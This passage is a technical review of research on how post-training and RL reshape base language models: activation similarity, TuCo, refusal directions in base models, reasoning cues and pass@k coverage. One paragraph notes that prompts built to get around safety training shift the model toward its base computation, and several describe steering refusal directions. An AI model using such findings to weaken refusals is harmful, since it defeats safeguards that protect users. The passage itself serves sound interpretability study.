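Fine-tuning went deeper only at the higher learning rate, which was a tenth of the average rate in pretraining instead of a hundredth. Even at that rate, attention in the compiled models shifted away from the old letter only if the data offered no shortcut. In the trained models, the probe lost some of its accuracy on the old count only if b had also been rare in pretraining. A model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining could learn to count them properly, but only if the data also sometimes broke the pattern. So how deep a change goes depends on the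 training settings and the data as well as on the base model.

These experiments mostly concern abilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove. They are good evidence that a model can stop showing an ability without losing it. They are weaker evidence about behaviours that post-training adds, because adding a behaviour may not involve hiding an existing mechanism.

### How much changes inside a language model

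Nobody knows the full list of an ordinary language model's abilities, so researchers compare its activations before and after training. How much the model appears to change depends heavily on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals or tool use. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and between the original and fine-tuned activations it stayed at 0.96 or above in every layer tested. But when a sparse autoencoder broke the same activations into features, the similarity at layer 22 of 26 fell to 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for mathematics.

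Small datasets produced much of this shift. After 400 of the 2,000 inference examples, the similarity of the features at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.74, and 50 examples of tool use reduced it to 0.87. Some of the changed features had no obvious link to the task. In the inference model, for instance, 40 per cent of the features that switched on or off at layer 22 were related to computer code.

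The two similarity scores are on different scales, though. A feature counts as active only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. Chopra also did not test whether the changed features affected the model's answers, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

The evidence for one of the study's main conclusions, that safety training acts unusually early in the network, is also doubtful. The study found 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method picked ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals show only that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. The 40 per cent figure for code is likewise four features out of ten.

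Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. At each layer ℓ, they feed the fine-tuned model's current state x_ℓ into both the fine-tuned layer and the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, PTC, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component, FTC:

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + PTC_ℓ + FTC_ℓ.

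They add up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compare the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTC_ℓ‖ / (‖Σ PTC_ℓ‖ + ‖Σ FTC_ℓ‖).

If the sums have sizes 9 and 1, fine-tuning contributes 0.1. This contribution was higher for chat prompts than for web text, and in eight of nine models it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89. Scaling the fine-tuning component also changed behaviour. Increasing it by 25 per cent made one Llama 2 model agree 24 per cent more with statements of Christian belief. The contribution was generally lower on prompts designed to get around safety training, and in most models it was lower still when the prompts succeeded. The base model's computation therefore remains available after fine-tuning, and some inputs increase its relative contribution.

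This split works for any fine-tuned model, however deeply training has changed it, because the second component is defined as whatever the first leaves over. It therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning is only a wrapper around the base model. The pretraining component also differs from what the base model would have computed on the same prompt, because from the second layer on it receives states that fine-tuning has already altered. TuCo measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution, and a small contribution can still decide an answer. Computing it requires both models, so it can describe a change but not predict one.

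In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement. The places where this pushed the model's verdict towards "true" were almost the same before and after post-training. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the maps of these places correlated at 0.98 or higher, but the researchers had set the lower half of the scale to zero, which hides small differences.

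They also copied activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model could not use. A simple wrapper would explain only the first result.

### Refusal in base models

Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, and the 13 LIMA examples suggest that a model can learn a rough version of this behaviour from very little data. Refusal would be a good candidate for prediction if base models already contained the mechanism for it.

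In chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared how strongly this direction was present in four base models and their chat versions, and found similar patterns. The paper concludes that safety training connects refusal to a feature the base model already has. In the terms of the toy film-review model, base models would detect the property without using it.

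Other results suggest that base models already use a refusal mechanism to some extent. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and chat models refused 90 per cent, while both refused 3 per cent of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened the existing mechanism. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to a base model's activations could also make the base model refuse.

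LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern. Its pretraining data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cannot include ChatGPT's refusals. More recent base models may refuse partly because their pretraining data contain many examples of chatbots refusing. If so, refusal takes little post-training because the models already learned some of it in pretraining.

Du and colleagues derived refusal directions separately from base and post-trained models and found that the two sets differed, which complicates forecasting. Directions from post-trained models worked in base models, but those from base models had little effect in post-trained ones. By contrast, the direction for whether a statement is true was similar in both and transferred well.

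This is compatible with the earlier results, which started from the chat model's direction and looked for it in the base model. Someone making a forecast doesn't have the chat model yet, so they can only look for a direction in the base model, and training may strengthen a different one. Refusal in base models is therefore good evidence that post-training builds on something already there, but it doesn't yet provide a way to predict what post-training will do.

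### What more data keeps improving

The strongest objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as

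P ∝ D^(1/b),

with a different constant b for each model and task. If b were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Such a curve has no point at which a small dataset has done all the work, although it must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

The team used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers of models trained on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall with more data, so style took fewer examples to learn than reasoning within the same training run.

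They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84 per cent of cases and the mathematics model's in fewer than 1 per cent. Judges who compare answers in this way may therefore miss much of what additional training improves, which weakens the LIMA study's evidence that 1,000 examples are enough.

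The last experiment tested how well models use new knowledge. The team wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. Some required only the fact itself, while others required a further step, such as naming the father of that year's most-streamed artist. The team compared the base model with a version that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts.

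Before fine-tuning on the events, the practised model answered 27 per cent of the harder questions and the base model 12 per cent. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 55 and 37 per cent, so both models gained about the same amount. When the prompt contained the relevant event instead, the practised model gained 44 points, reaching 71 per cent, while the base model gained 22, reaching 34 per cent. Post-training appears to have improved the model's ability to use a fact in its prompt more than its ability to learn one through fine-tuning.

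Defenders of the hypothesis reply that it must specify a performance level. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics problems. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones hardly helped further. A large part of the performance therefore takes little information to reach, while the last few points may need far more. Specifying a performance level reconciles LIMA with the data curves, but it means dropping the claim that a small dataset is enough for everything.

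Full post-training also raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. From the pretrained version they reached at most 58.4 per cent, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. From the post-trained version they reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The post-training data included the training problems for this test, which may explain part of the gain. The gap doesn't prove that post-training created a new ability, because there may be a better way to adapt the base model that nobody has found. But no method they tried brought out the ability in the base model with a small program.

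Researchers also disagree about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its final linear layer, and finds that mathematical reasoning requires more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead judge a change by how much information it needs, and they object that a short program need not act on the last layer. For example, a prompt of a few words changes no weights, yet it can affect the computation in every layer.

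### Where the inference fails

Inferring that a change is shallow because it took little training is safest for format and tone, and for training that merely suppresses something. Other evidence supports the inference in these cases, since formatting errors decline before reasoning improves much, and suppressed abilities survive and return quickly. The inference is weaker for refusal. Refusal takes little training to teach, and most of the base models studied have a related mechanism, but that mechanism changes during training.

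We cannot generally infer that a change is shallow from the fact that a small dataset or a short program was enough to produce it. That shows only that the change needed little added information. The data curves for reasoning contradict the broader claim that post-training as a whole needs little data and is superficial, but they do not contradict this inference, because they describe behaviours that take more than a small dataset to teach.

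A shallow change can also have a large effect on the results of later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on eight addition problems, each laid out in three lines with a wrong answer, then trained it with GRPO on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The resulting model solved 69 per cent of new problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the same RL without the eight examples and 61 per cent for RL after SFT on thousands of correct solutions.

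Misra and colleagues argue that the eight wrong sums taught the model how to lay out an answer, and that RL could then fill that layout with working methods. The sums can't have taught it arithmetic. Eight correct sums led to only 61 per cent accuracy, so the advantage of the wrong ones may be chance, and the study covers one small model and one dataset. But nearly all the other versions that started from such bare examples also did better than those that started from full solutions. Accuracy after SFT was almost unrelated to accuracy after RL, so a developer who judged SFT by its immediate effect on accuracy would have misjudged its value for RL.

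## What the base model already contains of reasoning

Misra and colleagues' explanation of the eight wrong sums assumes that the base model already had working methods of calculation, which RL could bring out. Several studies have looked for such methods in base models by comparing them with reasoning models. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025), are post-trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They often check their work and switch approaches partway through, which base models seldom do unprompted.

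### The direction behind "Wait"

A reasoning model backtracks when it interrupts a line of reasoning to re-examine it or try another, often in a sentence that begins with "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where this behavior comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek distilled this model from the much larger R1 by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text that R1 wrote.

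The researchers had the distilled model answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. They ran the same text through both the distilled model and the base model, then computed a direction for each from the activations h at layer 10 of 32:

v = mean(h shortly before backtracking) − mean(h at comparable positions in all the text).

This is the difference-of-means method. The directions that steered best came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. In "So the total comes to 14 apples. Wait, I forgot the basket", that would be near "So the total". Activations at "Wait" itself come too late to show what led the model to write it, and directions taken from there steered less well.

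Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. This worked about as well as adding the distilled model's own direction, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had the representation but did not use it to trigger backtracking, much as the toy film-review model detected British spelling without using it.

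The steering result is stronger evidence for this than the cosine similarity. The two averages would probably have been similar anyway, because both models processed the same text and fine-tuning often changes the overall direction of activations very little, as Chopra found. The direction is unlikely to come from reasoning models' output in the pretraining data, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before such models were publicly available.

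Ward and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The base model's direction does not directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract than those words. Adding the direction also had a much larger effect than the other changes they tried, such as adding the average activation. Random noise had some effect too, which they could not explain.

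The study covers only one reasoning model, and the direction explains only part of its backtracking. The direction is active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is present. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together. Their word count is also a rough measure of backtracking. At the strongest steering they checked, GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking, although the researchers accepted about 83 per cent of the sentences they reviewed.

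This study explains backtracking after the fact rather than forecasting it. The activations came from the base model, but the finished reasoning model wrote the text in which GPT-4o labelled the backtracking. To forecast it, researchers would have to find the direction in text that existed before the reasoning training, such as essays whose writers change their minds, and then predict which base models would easily learn to backtrack.

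### Low confidence as a possible trigger

The more abstract concept may be a lack of confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Each time a model proposed an answer, they added a prompt asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones.

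The resulting direction changed the models' stated confidence, as expected, and also whether they backtracked. In Olmo 3 32B, adding it after a proposed answer lowered the probability that a word like "Wait" would come next by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 points. A direction computed from backtracking itself changed this probability about as much but had much less effect on stated confidence.

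If Ward's direction also represents doubt, it would make sense for a base model to have it, because recognising doubt in a text helps the model predict what the writer will say next. But Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so the link between Ward's direction and doubt is a guess.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

A direction that triggers one habit is little evidence of whether the base model can carry out the reasoning that follows. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested whether it can by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model and a small set of steering directions.

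They first sorted the steps that reasoning models take. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. Its dictionary had between 5 and 50 features instead of the usual thousands, which forced it to group the sentences into broad categories. Another language model then described what the sentences in each category do.

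Next, they trained a steering vector for each category. They optimized each vector so that adding it to the base model's activations made the reasoning model's next sentence more likely and the base model's own continuation less likely. They also trained one general bias vector on random stretches of reasoning to capture the overall style, such as writing in the first person.

The hybrid model combines these parts. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along, and the reasoning model's activations show which category of step should come next. The researchers then add the matching vector to the base model's activations. They try several strengths and keep the token that the reasoning model finds most likely. No weights change, and the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is

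(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy).

The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model trained with RL, and the other four are distilled from R1.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
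| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already carry out the reasoning steps, and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. Their control experiments support the second claim less well. With QwQ-32B, the bias vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4 to 76.8 per cent, nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8 per cent, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2. Using the right vector at the right time therefore added about seven points, and much of the rest of the gain came from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model.

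The reasoning model also helps by choosing among candidate tokens, so the base model does not produce the hybrid's answers unaided. This selection can't by itself explain the full result, because the hybrid with random vectors did little better than the bias vector alone.

### Why distilled models may be harder to rebuild

On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 91 per cent of the gap for QwQ-32B but at most 58 per cent for any distilled model. QwQ-32B was the only RL-trained model in the comparison, so this difference may not be typical of RL and distillation.

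A few directions in the base model's activations may reproduce less of what a model learns through distillation than of what it learns through RL. If so, the likely reason is where the training text comes from. In RL, the model writes its own responses, so much of what RL strengthens is something the base model can already do. Distillation trains the model to imitate text from a larger model with different pretraining, including methods and habits that the smaller model might never have produced.

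The results fit this explanation only in part. The two Qwen2.5-32B rows compare both kinds of training on the same base model, and the hybrid recovered more of the gap for the RL-trained model, QwQ-32B, than for the distilled one. However, the base model's score differs by four points between those rows, so the measurements are somewhat noisy. On easier school mathematics, the hybrid recovered more for the distilled model (82 per cent, against 58 per cent for QwQ-32B), but the gaps there were only 2.2 and 3.8 points. Model size also matters, since the hybrid did worst with the two smallest models. Steering directions may be less precise in small models, and a hybrid's failure to match the trained model does not prove that the base model lacked the ability.

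If the contrast holds, a base model's internals should predict the results of RL better than the results of distillation, because predicting distillation also requires knowing what the teacher's text contains. Venhoff and colleagues did not make such a forecast, since they fitted the vectors to the finished model's sentences and the hybrid needs that model to select what to do next at every step.

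### Two tokens at the start of an answer

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) used much less help from outside the base model, fixing only the first two tokens of the model's answer and letting it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with RL. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, about the same as RL.

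The researchers found these cues without using a trained model or any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings that the base model was most likely to write, then sampled 16 answers with each opening to each of 30 problems. They chose the opening c with the lowest average entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. If all 16 samples agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1 bit. Agreement turned out to be a good guide to accuracy. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue scored within about one percentage point of the best of 500 openings.

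A cue helps to separate two things that RL might change. The probability of a whole response to a prompt x is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c),

where c is the opening and y is the rest. RL could make good openings more likely, or it could improve what the model writes after them. In Olmo-3-7B, RL raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the two models mostly made similar predictions if they had the same preceding text. To test which change mattered, the researchers let one model write the opening and the other continue.

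| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 42% |
| Base model | RL model | 44% |
| RL model | Base model | 78% |
| RL model | RL model | 75% |

On this test, nearly all of the gain from RL came from the opening. Making the cue more likely by editing a single weight matrix in the base model recovered most of that gain. The cue also made answers longer, but length alone does not explain its effect, because some other openings made answers twice as long as those written with no cue, and less accurate.

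*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) also finds that the first tokens can determine how a model reasons. Openings such as "Okay" lead to backtracking, while those such as "To" lead to a direct solution. Backtracking helped on unfamiliar problems such as addition in base 7, but the direct style worked better where checking was usually unnecessary.

A gain that depends on the opening can shrink when the prompt is reworded. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with RL and found that it solved 90 per cent of MATH-500 with its training prompt but only 54 per cent with a differently worded one. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised this to 92 per cent. RL had taught the model to start well with the training prompt but not with the other one.

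### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The word "Okay" probably works because of the text the model was trained on. It opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning texts in Olmo-3-7B's midtraining data. To test whether such associations cause the effect, the researchers took a checkpoint from before midtraining and trained it on 10 billion tokens of that data with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout.

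With the original data, answers that began with "Chicken" were correct 2.4 per cent of the time, because the model tended to invent problems about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, accuracy was 37.2 per cent, close to the 38.3 per cent for "Okay" in the same model. "Okay" still worked because the model had already learned to associate it with reasoning before midtraining. When the researchers also put "Okay" in front of short questions in the data, the model wrote a new question after it, and accuracy with "Okay" fell to 0.2 per cent. In a run on the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 77 per cent.

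An instruction in the prompt can also get its effect from the training data. After researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

These experiments qualify the claim that reasoning is already in the base model. Some of what RL appeared to teach Olmo-3-7B came from earlier training. The model had seen many worked examples of long reasoning before RL began, so RL could give a large gain by making it start its answers like those examples.

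### Could the cue have served as a forecast?

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a forecast. The researchers chose each cue using only the base model, and RL then made that cue or a related opening more likely. They did not use the cue to predict accuracy after RL, but their MATH-500 results show how accurate such a prediction would have been.

| Model | Base, no cue | Base with cue | After RL, no cue |
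|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 19% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 72% | 75% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 87% | 87% |

Accuracy with the cue is within five points of accuracy after RL for four of the five models, and estimates it much better than accuracy without the cue does. But accuracy without the cue ranks the models at least as well, and five models are too few to establish a rule. The estimate is also worse on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, Olmo-3-7B solved 12 per cent of the problems without the cue, 23 per cent with it and 35 per cent after RL. Accuracy with the cue is measured from what the base model writes, so its success does not show that activations or circuits would predict accuracy after RL well.

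Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. None of the opening cues that Wang and colleagues tested helped it much. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 19 per cent of the problems, and every cue lowered that score. The same base model did not backtrack when Ward and colleagues steered it, and Venhoff and colleagues recovered only 3 per cent of its gap on MATH-500. It contains a direction related to backtracking, but none of these methods got it to reason well on hard problems. Distillation nevertheless raised its score to 80 per cent, so a weak response to steering or cues does not mean that post-training will fail.

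Earlier work on smaller models had found a similar difference between the Llama and Qwen families. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with RL on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Before RL, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more than Llama did, and it improved far more with training. After the researchers trained Llama on text that contained these behaviours, RL improved it about as much as it improved Qwen.

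This is stronger causal evidence than the other studies provide, because the researchers changed the starting model and then repeated the RL. It is of limited use for forecasting because it compares only two models and measures their behaviour instead of their internals.

### Behaviours that training makes more common

Predicting that a model will learn to backtrack is not the same as predicting that it will give more correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 responses from 15 reasoning and ordinary instruction-tuned models, some of which also process images. GPT-4o labelled each response for nine behaviours, and the researchers computed a measure they call Behavioral Lift:

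Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

If a model is right in 70 per cent of responses with a behaviour and 60 per cent of those without it, the lift is 10 points. The table gives the lift for text-only models. The last column compares eight responses to the same question from one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. The shares are ranges across all benchmarks, except the shares for calibrated confidence, which come from MATH-500.

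| Behaviour | Share in reasoning models | Share in instruction-tuned models | Lift, in points | Lift on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66% | 68% | +80 | +31 |

Most of the behaviours that were much more common in reasoning models predicted correct answers poorly. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was a far better predictor, but it was no more common in reasoning models than in other models. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that much backtracking achieves little. In 84 to 89 per cent of their models' responses, the model never changed its answer, although it typically proposed that answer several times.

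Self-correction looks more useful in the last column. Models correct themselves more often on hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong, and this lowers the overall lift of self-correction. Among responses to the same question, those with self-correction are clearly more likely to succeed. Self-correction was especially common in responses that recovered from an earlier mistake.

The figure for calibrated confidence may be too high. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues checked the labels against other models and human judgement but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

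Lift is also only a correlation. The study doesn't measure base models, so it can't show which of these behaviours were present before post-training, but it does show that the difference can arise before RL. The researchers compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B that shared a base model and had so far received only SFT. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5 per cent of responses, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary assistant version.

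## How far reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

RL can reward only answers that the model writes, so it has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is in practice. In some experiments, RL mainly made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. In others, trained models solved problems that the base model had failed in hundreds of attempts.

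### Why RL needs an occasional success

Most of these experiments use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of G answers to the same problem. An automatic check gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the probability of answer i according to its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out the consequences. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is √63, or about 7.9, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.13. A single success therefore has a strong effect, but the model has to produce it first.

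Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that 64 independent attempts contain at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 per cent. In the other 94 per cent of cases, the group teaches the model nothing. If the success rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be 47 per cent. Anything that makes success slightly more common, such as a few worked examples, can therefore make a problem far more useful for RL.

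### Reading a pass@k curve

Pass@k measures a model's coverage, meaning how much of a test set it can solve within k attempts. Researchers usually sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. As *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) explains, this is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. If one answer in four is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

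A pass@k curve plots pass@k, averaged over all problems, against k. Its left end, pass@1, is ordinary accuracy, and its right end shows coverage. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time, and after RL it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. RL has raised pass@1 from 5 to 60 per cent, which makes the model much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has also reduced the number of problems the model can solve from ten to six. The base model overtakes the RL model at k = 18 and reaches 96 per cent at k = 64, while the RL model stays at 60 per cent.

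These curves can mislead in several ways. A model may reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely as k grows. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a true success rate of just over 1 per cent, which would give a group of 16 answers a 17 per cent chance of containing a success. The curves also don't show which methods a model used. Many studies rely on the AIME competition, which has 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

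### Evidence that RL mostly sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate by comparing how models performed on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after RL. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 fell.

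The team checked whether lucky guesses could explain this. On a school mathematics test, the base model solved each of 25 problems in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. They read the correct answers and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of these problems. The base model also assigned the RL model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, although the team tested this on only two problems.

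By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model across the whole curve. This fits the earlier finding that steering a base model recovered less of what models learned from distillation than of what they learned from RL.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same pattern inside a model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction in all of them. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already had some post-training. RL substantially changed only about ten features. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators and formatting, such as breaks between steps.

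Steering with these features had nearly the same effect as a short RL run. Steering raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, and RL raised it to 17.5 per cent. When format was ignored, RL raised accuracy only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent. The short run therefore mainly taught the model to use the required format.

The team also studied 29 school mathematics problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But these problems were not very hard for it, since it solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts on average, and 16 attempts were enough for 91 per cent. The result is good evidence of sharpening on such problems, but it doesn't show what RL can do when the base model almost never succeeds.

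Other results from Du, Tang and colleagues suggest that RL can do more than improve formatting. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format to 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for the starting model. In a separate comparison, worked examples in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics from 40 to 75 per cent, while RL raised it to 76 per cent. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36 to 45 per cent, while RL raised it to 61 per cent. Prompting produced nearly all of RL's gain on the easier test but only about a third of it on the harder one.

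### Making hard problems reachable

Cai and colleagues try to expand coverage by finding the problems that ordinary RL can't learn from. They sample 256 answers to each training problem and select some of the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they fine-tune the weaker model on those solutions. They then apply GRPO to a range of problems that includes hard ones but still gives the model some successes. They repeat the whole process three times.

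The team tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least three of which had already been post-trained. The method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

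This shows that a training process that includes RL can expand coverage, but not that RL itself supplied the new methods. The models may have learned them from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation. Separating the two explanations would require testing models trained on the same solutions without the RL that followed, and the paper reports no such comparison. Its tables also give different values for some pass@1 scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, one table gives 63.9 per cent after the full process and another gives 46.1.

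Gains from training without a teacher's correct solutions would be better evidence that RL can expand what the base model can do. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on about 8,800 problems. Each prompt also contained a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem. Mathstral had to ignore this draft and solve the given problem. In testing, "N/A" replaced the draft. The table gives pass@1024 on three years of the AIME, averaged over two runs.

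| Model and test prompt | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, own chat format | 72.3% | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Original model, "N/A" prompt | 66.1% | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary RL, "N/A" prompt | 73.0% | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| RL with mismatched wrong drafts, "N/A" prompt | 68.3% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| RL with mismatched wrong drafts, chat format | 70.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |

With the "N/A" prompt, the model trained on wrong drafts had the best coverage on the 2025 and 2026 problems. Of the 60 problems from those years, it solved 13 that the original model never solved in its own chat format, and failed to solve two that the original could. Drafts with correct answers, or wrong drafts about the same problem, did not work as well. The wrong drafts may have helped by making the model's answers more varied, which gives RL a wider range of answers to reinforce.

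The size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. When both models used the chat format, the trained model led by only about 3 points in each of these two years. It also fell behind the original model on the 2024 problems, which Deng discounts because the models may have seen them in earlier training. With 30 problems a year and two runs, this is an interesting but not a strong counterexample to the claim that RL only sharpens the base model.

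### The few tokens that matter

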